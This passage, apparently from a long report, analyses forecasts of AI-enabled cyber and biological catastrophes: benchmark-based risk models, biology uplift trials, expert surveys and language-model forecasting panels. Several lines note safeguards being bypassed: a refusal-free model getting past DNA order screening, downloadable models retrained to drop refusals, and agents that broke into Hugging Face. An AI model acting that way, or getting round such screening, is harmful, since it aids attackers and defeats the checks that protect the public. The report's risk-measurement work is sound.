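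This structure captures how one advance in AI can affect many steps at once. Suppose an attack has nine steps, each with an 80% chance of success if AI is highly capable and 40% if it isn't, and both cases are equally likely. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is 13.4% in the first case and 0.03% in the second, for an average of 6.7%. Ignoring the shared cause and using the average chance for each step, 60%, would give only 1%.

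A forecaster who is unsure how capable AI will be can also assign probabilities to the possible scores. For example, weighting the last two columns of the ransomware table equally gives an expected loss of about $425 million.

The same calculation can work backwards from evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain group has AI able to exhaust the benchmarks, and a 70% chance that the baseline applies. If the group then succeeds in an attack, the success rates in the table imply that the investigator should raise the 30% to (0.3 × 14.1%) / (0.3 × 14.1% + 0.7 × 6.4%), or about 49%. Enough such incidents could correct the experts' judgement, which a simulation that only runs forwards cannot do.

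SaferAI uses its networks only in the forward direction, from test scores to losses. Murray and colleagues note that the networks are too simple for some other estimates, such as the probability that one step succeeds given that another has. A fuller network would need many more estimates from the experts, who already had to give 50 in each round. It would also need reports of both failed and successful attacks, which criminals and their victims seldom publish.

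### When AI outgrows the test

A set of tasks ranked by difficulty is useful only while AI can solve some of them but not all. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025. By the autumn of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks Anthropic tested it on, including nearly all of the easy ones but only 14% of the hard ones. BountyBench was further from being fully solved, with a best score of 12.5%.

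Those scores are about a year old. Claude Mythos, a 2026 model, quickly produced a working attack in Anthropic's tests. That speed can't be converted into a Cybench or BountyBench score, but it suggests that the columns for late 2025 understate what the best models can do now.

Once a model solves the hardest task on the ladder, the method can't distinguish it from a better one. In the ransomware example, it would assign an expected loss of about $590 million both to a model that had barely solved that task and to one that could run the whole attack unaided, so the estimate would stop rising just as the risk became more serious. Researchers would then have to find a harder benchmark and ask the experts again, which removes much of the advantage of a curve that anyone can consult.

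Even below the top, placing a model on the ladder takes some guesswork, because models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, though it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

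The human experts had not been asked about the 14th task, so the researchers used the nearest easier task that the experts had been asked about. That task is ranked 13th in the study's text but 16th in its table. If the table is right, the human estimates for late-2025 AI describe a slightly more capable system than the researchers intended.

Harder puzzles would extend the test's range of difficulty, but experts would still have to guess how much solving puzzles helps a criminal, so the disagreement from the pilot would remain. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. These studies measure a step of the attack more directly, but they can only test AI systems that already exist, and nobody could run a realistic one on a state's best hackers.

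## Can biology tests and laboratory trials stand in for attacks that have not happened?

Biologists have already run the kind of uplift study that Murray and colleagues recommend for hacking. They have also written tests of laboratory knowledge on which AI models now outscore virologists. Both stand in for evidence about real attacks, but each covers only some of the steps between using an AI model and causing an outbreak.

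| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes a written test | Whether the AI knows the answer | Whether a beginner can get that answer from it and tell that it is right |
| A beginner uses AI at a computer | Whether the two together reach the answer | Whether the beginner can carry it out by hand |
| A beginner uses AI in a laboratory | Whether the work succeeds with equipment and materials to hand | Whether anyone wants to cause harm, can obtain what they need and escapes detection |

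### What the virology test asks

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Each of its 322 questions describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test covers methods with both peaceful and harmful uses but leaves out openly hazardous material. Many of the questions require tacit knowledge, the unwritten laboratory skill that sceptics see as the main barrier for amateurs.

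Virologists averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities, even with internet access, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. Their scores were low partly because an answer counts only if it selects every correct option. If a question listed five statements, someone who judged each one correctly 74% of the time would get all five right only 22% of the time, while someone who was right 88% of the time would score 53%. A moderate advantage in knowledge can therefore produce a large gap in scores.

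OpenAI's o3 scored 44% in April 2025, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, an independent tracker. That score was better than 94% of the virologists' (METR, 2026) and met the condition for the 1.5% forecast in the 2025 survey. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert SecureBio had tested. Its successor scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

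Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives higher scores, 55–61%, for the latest models in early 2026. The difference may come from the version of the test, since SecureBio scores the questions without images separately. Either way, comparing the models with people is no longer informative. About three dozen experts took portions of the test, and once a model has outscored them all, a few more points are weak evidence of what it could help someone do.

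### Beginners at a computer

An AI model that can answer a question correctly helps a beginner only if the beginner can get that answer from it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Average accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and more than 17% with AI. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with AI.

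On the VCT, novices with AI scored 28%, better than the virologists but only about half of what the newest models score alone. Much of the AI's knowledge did not reach the novices' answers. The benefit varied by task. On one coding exercise, the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without it, but on long written virology questions, the group with AI did no better than the group without it (0.53 against 0.58).

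Biology tests suit AI unusually well because they require only a correct answer on the screen. In a laboratory, a person still has to choose the materials, do the work by hand and notice when it has gone wrong.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in a physical laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants, who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

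Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

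The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

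### Why nine successes settle so little

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have missed a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice the internet group's rate, the difference would not have been significant (p ≈ 0.14). For a significant result, the AI group would have needed 13 successes, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

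The researchers also used a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI raises the chance of success. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance. Few people completed the harder tasks, so much of the information behind the estimate probably comes from the easier ones.

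The model estimates a 1.32-fold increase for the sequence of three core tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. This is well below the 2.9-fold increase that comes from multiplying 1.42 together once for each task, probably because people who managed the hardest task had mostly managed the easier ones anyway, so help with the easier ones added few complete successes.

Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at every earlier step of that task. It does suggest that AI helped people get started. Together, the results are strong evidence against a tenfold effect from the models of mid-2025, but they can't distinguish between no effect and a doubling.

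### Why the trial does not cover 2026 models

The participants mostly used o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and other models of that period. GPT-5 was available for only about the last dozen sessions. How much the result applies to later models depends on why the participants failed.

If participants failed because they lacked hands-on practice, better advice would help only a little. But growing cells, which biologists had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher, went much better than Hong and colleagues had assumed. DNA assembly went badly, and the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for it. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the study, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

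Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and the think tank RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. They find that the models in the trial frequently gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models give more accurate advice. Better models remove this kind of obstacle, so the trial is less reassuring about 2026 than its headline result suggests. However, no randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models has yet appeared, and nobody has shown that beginners given the better advice would succeed.

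Biologists also disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells in eight weeks, but few completed all three core tasks, even with equipment and materials provided.

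The trial differed from a real attempt in other ways too. Active Site supplied the laboratory, simplified the DNA work and let people attempt tasks separately, which made success easier. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, and in Righetti's model most of the expected successes among science graduates come from people who persist for at least a year. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models an image of their work. Real attackers might use AI better than the participants did, or have far worse facilities.

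Trials also take so long that newer models come out before they finish. METR notes that four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and proposes a new trial about every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million, so finding people able to run one is a bigger obstacle than money.

Even regular trials of beginners would not show how much AI helps experts. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic tested this help with its own models. Participants' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without AI, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results were reported without uncertainty intervals, so these differences between models may not be real.

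### From a trial result to an outbreak

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how future trial results would change their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median forecast roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%, if beginners with AI completed the core tasks at five times the rate of those without it (25% versus 5%).

Part of the explanation is that beginners are only one source of risk. If they account for a share s of the current risk, and AI multiplies their part by u, the total risk is multiplied by 1 − s + s × u. If s is one third and u is 5, the total is multiplied by 2.3, which raises the risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. If u is 10, the risk rises to 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3% for a trial in which half of the beginners with AI succeed. Parry and colleagues did not ask for this share, but judging by the medians, forecasters seem to have attributed about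 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3% to accidents, states and trained biologists, which a trial of beginners does not measure.

Intent, access and detection also affect the risk. Suppose one capable person in ten million tries to cause an epidemic. If AI makes five times as many people capable and nothing else changes, there will be five times as many attempts. Rare intent keeps the risk low, but does not by itself reduce this fivefold increase. The increase would be smaller only if the newly capable people were less dangerous than those who were capable before.

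Righetti assumed that science graduates without a biology doctorate are a tenth as likely to attempt an attack as people with one, and less than half as likely to overcome practical obstacles. Someone who needs AI to grow cells will probably also struggle to buy materials without attracting attention. Active Site's trial didn't test whether people would attempt an attack or could buy materials unnoticed, because Active Site provided the materials and everyone's purpose was legitimate.

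Attackers may also get less help than the trial's participants did, since most public models have safeguards. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology requests while answering 99% of safe ones. This protection is weaker for models that anyone can download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests of all kinds, but anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to remove that behaviour.

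AI could also make the factor larger by weakening the other barriers, and a trial that covers only laboratory work would not measure that effect. In most of SecureBio's attempts, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals got past one commercial system for screening DNA orders, although the approach would be inconvenient in practice.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how the results of the completed trial would change the total risk. A 1.32-fold increase in completing the core sequence would raise it by about 11%, from 0.3% to 0.33%. A 2.35-fold increase, the upper end of the interval, would raise it to about 0.44%. Both changes are much smaller than the disagreement between the forecasters.

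The trial's result surprised most of the forecasters. After learning it, they did not expect a fivefold effect soon, and predicted that 7% of beginners with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### Estimates that no attack can check

Anterola and colleagues tried to build a full risk model for biological attacks, similar to their model for hacking. The biological model divides an attack into six stages, from planning to evading the authorities, and multiplies the chances of success at each.

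This structure limits how much AI can help at any single stage. If a beginner already has a 50% chance of getting through the planning stage, perfect advice there can at most double the overall chance. Anterola and colleagues think AI has already given most of the help it can with planning, whereas the later stages depend more on physical work and practical skill. They have no measure of how AI affects the attack's final physical stage. The VCT and Active Site's trial each cover only part of the chain.

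Treating every stage as a single obstacle can also make attacks look harder than they are. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Anterola and colleagues think two of the six stages work this way, but acknowledge that experts dispute this.

Their main objection applies to every biological risk model. Researchers can check a model of cybercrime against records of attempts, break-ins and losses, and correct it when it is wrong. For sophisticated biological attacks by modern groups, there are no comparable records of how many people try, how often they succeed or how many people die. Asking more experts can make the estimates more consistent, but it cannot show that the estimates are right.

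Researchers can check some parts of a model of biological attacks against laboratory trials, tests of DNA suppliers and failed plots. These checks can't confirm the model's final probability, because a model that passed them all could still be wrong about how the parts combine or who would attack. Forecasts of cyberattacks have a similar limit, since records of ordinary cybercrime can't confirm an estimate for a worm that causes $10 billion in damage.

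Anterola and colleagues therefore decline to set a numerical limit for biological risk. They propose that all AI developers use the same procedure, in which panels of experts, including specialists in biological weapons and in defence against them, estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack. A Monte Carlo simulation would combine the estimates to show how much AI might increase the attack's chance of success. Developers would have to act if the 90th percentile of the simulated increase passed a limit set beforehand, such as twofold, and the increase came mainly from the physical and practical stages. The model would also have to beat experts on the VCT, which current models already do.

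A rule based on the 90th percentile is cautious, because a one-in-ten chance of a doubling is enough to trigger it. Imprecise estimates also make it more likely to trigger. The Active Site trial illustrates this, although it covers too few stages for a real application of the rule. If its estimates follow a log-normal distribution, the 90th percentile is about 1.9 for the core sequence and 2.1 for a typical task. The trial found no significant benefit from AI, yet its results would fall almost exactly on the twofold limit. A trial with four times as many participants and the same central estimate would fall well below that limit.

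## What do broad expert panels and language models forecast?

Anterola and colleagues want panels of specialists to estimate each stage of a biological attack. Other researchers have put broader questions to larger groups and, since September 2026, to AI models. In one survey, the median AI expert's answers imply roughly a 15% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. In another, experts gave an average chance of 21% that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would do catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Harm that severe would also meet the first survey's threshold, so it can't be more likely. Either the surveys measured different things or at least one group's forecast is badly wrong.

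### A 62% chance of 50 deaths

The lower figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in waves. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if the event happens, there is a 25% chance it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' 62% by 25% gives a 15.5% chance by 2031, but this is an approximation because the figures are medians.

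LEAP's question counts an event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and these thresholds are very unequal. Righetti valued 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, which makes 50 deaths worth about $400 million, or 1/240 of the damage threshold. An event is therefore much more likely to qualify through deaths, and one power grid failure or airliner crash could be enough. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) describes a paper on AI-enabled terrorism that uses a more even threshold, which its researchers took from AI laws, of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

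Respondents most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. The 62% therefore includes many accidents and is weak evidence about pandemics or cyberattacks on the scale of NotPetya.

LEAP also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave it a 0.08% chance by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 1% and 5% if progress is rapid. The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050, but the 2030 figure rises about twelvefold.

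### What losses reported to the FBI can show

In the same wave, experts forecast the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI. These losses doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In 2030, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, but can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The last row of the table shows what losses would be if they kept growing at their 2022 to 2025 rate of about 27% a year.

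| Reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress, median expert | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress, median expert | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Recent growth continues | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

Experts forecast 2031 losses 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, but both forecasts are below the recent trend. In the rapid scenario, losses grow by nearly half in 2026 but by only about 12% a year after 2028, when AI is most capable. Experts may expect defences to catch up, or they may have underestimated compound growth, as people often do. Even with rapid progress, they gave only a one-in-four chance that 2031 losses would reach $93 billion, which is slightly above the trend.

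The forecasts for the two scenarios already differ by $6 billion in 2026, a year that was nearly half over when the survey closed. AI progress between then and 2030 can explain little of that gap. Experts probably reasoned that a world heading for rapid progress would already have more AI-enabled crime. Later AI progress therefore doesn't account for all of the $24 billion gap in 2031.

Many respondents expected deception to drive the losses, through deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages. Reported losses are a reasonable proxy for that kind of crime, apart from changes in how many victims report it, but a poor one for the damage from a destructive worm. The eight firms in the main study of NotPetya's cost reported $1.8 billion in losses, about 9% of the FBI's total for 2025, and some of those firms were not American. Most of the damage fell on their customers, who would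 have had little reason to report a crime because nobody had attacked their own computers. A second NotPetya could therefore add less to the FBI's total than the $4 billion increase that experts expect in 2026 even if AI progress is slow.

### The MIT Delphi study

The 21% comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

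MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines harm as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage of similar gravity to things like democracy or privacy. Its category of weapons and cyberattacks combines cyber weapons with autonomous, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, so the study has no separate figure for either cyberattacks or epidemics.

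Experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from this category was 21.0% (95% interval for the average: 15.1% to 27.5%), though individual answers varied far more. The average fell to 12% when experts assumed that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues kept that description brief to avoid anchoring anyone on a particular number, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

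Experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophic harm, and gave 18 of them at least 10%. If the risks were independent, these figures would imply at least an 89% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against combining the figures, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Even allowing for overlap, the two surveys still disagree, because the chance of any catastrophe is at least as high as the chance of one particular kind.

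### Why the two surveys seem to disagree

| | LEAP | MIT Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2031 | Late 2030 |
| What counts | One event driven by AI | Harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks |
| Deaths | At least 50 | More than 1 million |
| Damage | $100 billion | More than $100 billion |
| Other harm | None | Civilisation-scale harm to rights, democracy or privacy |
| Chance | 15.5%, from two medians | 21.0%, a mean |

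The surveys may have counted damage differently. LEAP's question was about a single event, while the Delphi experts judged how much harm each risk would do over five years. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This suggests that experts could add up many smaller incidents. If so, AI-enabled attacks would reach the catastrophic level by causing only $20 billion of damage a year for five years. GovAI estimates that businesses alone lose about $200 billion a year to cybercrime, so AI would have to account for about a tenth of those losses. On this reading, the Delphi estimate of 21% looks low.

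The figure is also a mean, which a few high answers can pull up. Suppose nine experts give chances of 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 85%. Their median is 5%, but their mean is 21%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so reporting medians would probably have lowered the figure, although it is unclear by how much.

The format may have raised the answers too. People who must divide points among a fixed list of options tend to give some to every option. An even division would put 20% on catastrophic harm, close to the actual average. The average severity was 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3 for an even division, so the experts did not divide their points evenly. But an expert who believed the chance of catastrophic harm was 0.2% would have had to enter a fifth of a point or leave the option empty. Even with mitigations, the chance of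 catastrophic harm stayed at 5% or more for every risk, including exposure to toxic content and AI that performs worse for some groups of people. Those two risks have no obvious route to a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so part of the 5% is probably an effect of the format.

The choice of experts is harder to assess. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a public form on which people could nominate themselves, and 20% of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Specialists who choose to answer a survey about their own field may be more worried than others. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and cite research in which experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. However, LEAP's superforecasters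 gave a higher chance than its experts, and using the superforecasters' 70% would raise the 15.5% only to 17.5%.

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic survey put the risk at 1.5% a year if AI matched top virologists, or about 7% over five years. Epidemics with more than a million deaths would be less likely still, so by this estimate epidemics alone can't account for most of the 21%.

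In the spring of 2026, Sentinel, a team that forecasts global risks, put the chance of a cyberattack or campaign costing more than $15 billion within a year at 14%, with a range from 5% to 25%. It put the 95th percentile of the damage at $78 billion, meaning a 5% chance of more. A power law through those two points gives about a 4% yearly chance of damage above $100 billion, or roughly 20% over five years. Sentinel's forecast includes attacks that don't involve AI, and its forecasters disagreed widely, with estimates of the 95th percentile from $10 billion to $300 billion. Still, by this calculation, the 21% is close to what some experienced forecasters expect from cyberattacks if the measure is dollars.

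If Sentinel is right, LEAP's 15.5% may be too low, because it covers all AI-driven events, including those that kill only 50 people. LEAP's experts may have expected most large cyberattacks not to count as AI-driven, or they may have thought mainly about deaths. Nobody has asked the same people both surveys' questions, so we can't tell how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. The difference in definitions could account for all of it, though, and the 21% is not an estimate of the chance of an attack that kills a million people.

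### Forecasts from four language models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which language models make all the forecasts. AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, with at most one from each model family. When AIRO launched in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The dashboard shows each model's forecast and the median of the four.

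The table compares the forecasts the models made on 10 September with LEAP's median expert forecasts from early summer. Both concern a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, although the questions were not identical.

| Deadline | Caused by AI: models | Caused by AI: experts | Any cause: models | Any cause: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
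| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was three times the experts' estimate. The models' forecasts imply a yearly risk of about 0.3% between 2031 and 2050, falling by half after 2050. The yearly risk between 2031 and 2050 is roughly thirty times the risk for the first twelve months, so almost all of the total risk depends on AI systems that have not been built yet.

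The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, and the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so both of those must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5 was the exception. Replacing one of the four models can change the median even if nothing in the world has changed. In October, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gave the 2050 forecast as less than 5% for AI, although it was still 8.5% for any cause. He does not say why the AI figure had fallen.

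AIRO also forecasts smaller harms from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. According to Harford, the thresholds start at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. The institute's launch post gives numbers only for global catastrophes. The epidemic and cyber forecasts are on the dashboard, which the institute updates regularly. Each threshold combines deaths, illness and economic damage, so at one level either 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage is enough. An epidemic that killed 20,000 people but closed much of the world's economy would count, though not in the institute's earlier survey, which covered only deaths. AIRO also adds up the harm from separate incidents, as the Delphi experts may have done.

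The dollar value assigned to a death also matters. AIRO's figure is $2.2 million, about a quarter of what Righetti's comparison implies. A loss equivalent to 100,000 deaths would be $220 billion at AIRO's rate but more than $800 billion at Righetti's. Halstead and Righetti's worst case for a worm in 2017, about $100 billion, is below both.

AIRO also includes a conditional forecast, in which each model predicts the highest score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risk if the actual score is higher than predicted. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42. LEAP's experts estimated a risk twelve times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. These results aren't directly comparable, because a 75th-percentile score after six months is a much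 smaller change than the difference between LEAP's two scenarios.

### A Delphi panel of language models

AIRO's models produce their estimates separately. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, instead used five copies of one model as a Delphi panel. Each copy received the same evidence but a different persona, such as a malware specialist or an intelligence analyst, and produced an estimate with reasons. Another copy wrote an anonymised summary of the answers, and the five then revised their estimates.

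Nobody knows the true chance that a given attack succeeds, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. Across three benchmarks, estimates from the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems' scores.

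Much of the 0.97 correlation on BountyBench comes from knowing that systems do better at some types of task than others, and the correlation within each type was only 0.71. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and below zero on the other two. This suggests the panels' skill came mostly from knowing which AI systems are good. That is useful evidence that they apply relevant knowledge, but ranking familiar systems is much easier than estimating how many criminals will attack next year. On one benchmark, the panels also made their largest errors when the hidden system was better than every system they had seen, and forecasting catastrophes requires the same kind of extrapolation.

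Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies. In SaferAI's two-hour trial on malicious software, GPT-5.1's panel differed from the more pessimistic human group by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Opus 4.1's panel by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's panel must have been at least 11.6 points from the less pessimistic group. Opus 4.1's panel was even further from that group because its estimates were higher than those of the pessimistic group. Each human group had so few people that agreement with either is weak evidence of accuracy.

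In SaferAI's ransomware study, the models matched the human medians well on probabilities but less well on the number of attackers and attempts. They also estimated ransom payments below the level without AI. Lorenz and Fritz traced this to the instructions, which listed an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. In each panel, four of the five panellists had multiplied the two to get $165,000, but the question asked for the amount paid by victims who do pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. Multiplying by 30% lowers the estimate by 70%, which is also the largest shortfall SaferAI reported for its own simulated experts. Those experts may have made the same mistake, although nobody has shown that they did.

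The third study concerned how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under high warming, both model panels had medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. In all three studies, the models' forecasts were closest to the human experts' near known values and differed most on distant extrapolations. This is a reason to be cautious about AIRO's forecasts for 2050 and 2100.

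### Speed and shared errors

Language models can produce forecasts faster than expert panels. A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months. The MIT team collected its last answers in November 2025 and published in June 2026. LEAP's ninth wave closed a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its cybercrime forecasts don't reflect that attack. The institute published AIRO's forecasts the day after the models made them. Models can also answer hundreds of related questions, while the workload on SaferAI's experts limited what the researchers could ask.

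Researchers can also change one piece of evidence and rerun a model panel. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice measurements from after 2018, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11–28%. A human panel would remember its earlier answers and might stick to them. Model panels therefore have an advantage over human panels in showing how much each piece of evidence affects a forecast, even if the forecast is wrong.

The main weakness is that several models may provide little more than one independent forecast. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model gave estimates 2.4 percentage points apart in the first round and only 0.5 points apart after discussion. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after discussion. Giving one model five personas therefore adds very little diversity. Using different models adds more, but all four in AIRO come from two companies,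 and leading models are trained on much of the same text. That text probably includes published surveys of experts, in which case agreement between models and experts isn't independent confirmation either.

Averaging forecasts helps less when the forecasters, whether human or AI, share errors. If four forecasters make independent errors of similar size, averaging their answers halves the typical error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it by only 8%, and the four are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The 0.8 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation between AIRO's models on catastrophes.

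Agreement within a model panel can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. On the hacking benchmarks, the panellists' stated ranges contained the true score only 39–80% of the time. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the spread of the panellists' answers before discussion and from differences between models.

No panel can check its forecasts against catastrophes that have not happened. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI, unlike most numerical forecasts, are not produced by a validated method. This objection does not apply to every forecast about AI. Some of LEAP's questions, such as those about losses reported to the FBI, will have clear answers within a year or two, and one of the essay's authors advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable.

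Harford sees the same advantage in AIRO's lower thresholds, since people can observe smaller losses and may learn something from them about larger ones. How much they learn depends on the tail of the loss distribution. Suppose two forecasters both give a 20% yearly chance of a cyberattack costing at least $1 billion, and ten years of attacks show that they were right. If one assumes a power law with an exponent of 0.62 and the other an exponent of 1.5, the first expects an attack costing at least $220 billion about once in 140 years and the second about once in 16,000 years. Those ten years would include only about two attacks above $1 billion, too few to show much about which forecaster was right about the larger one.

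## How accurate have these forecasts been?

Nobody can yet say whether the main forecasts are accurate, because the events they describe are too rare. The median expert in the epidemic survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. Even a lifetime of observation would barely show which figure is closer to the truth. But forecasters have also predicted test scores, the result of a laboratory trial and the speed of AI progress, and some of those predictions can now be compared with what happened.

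### Ninety-one quiet years

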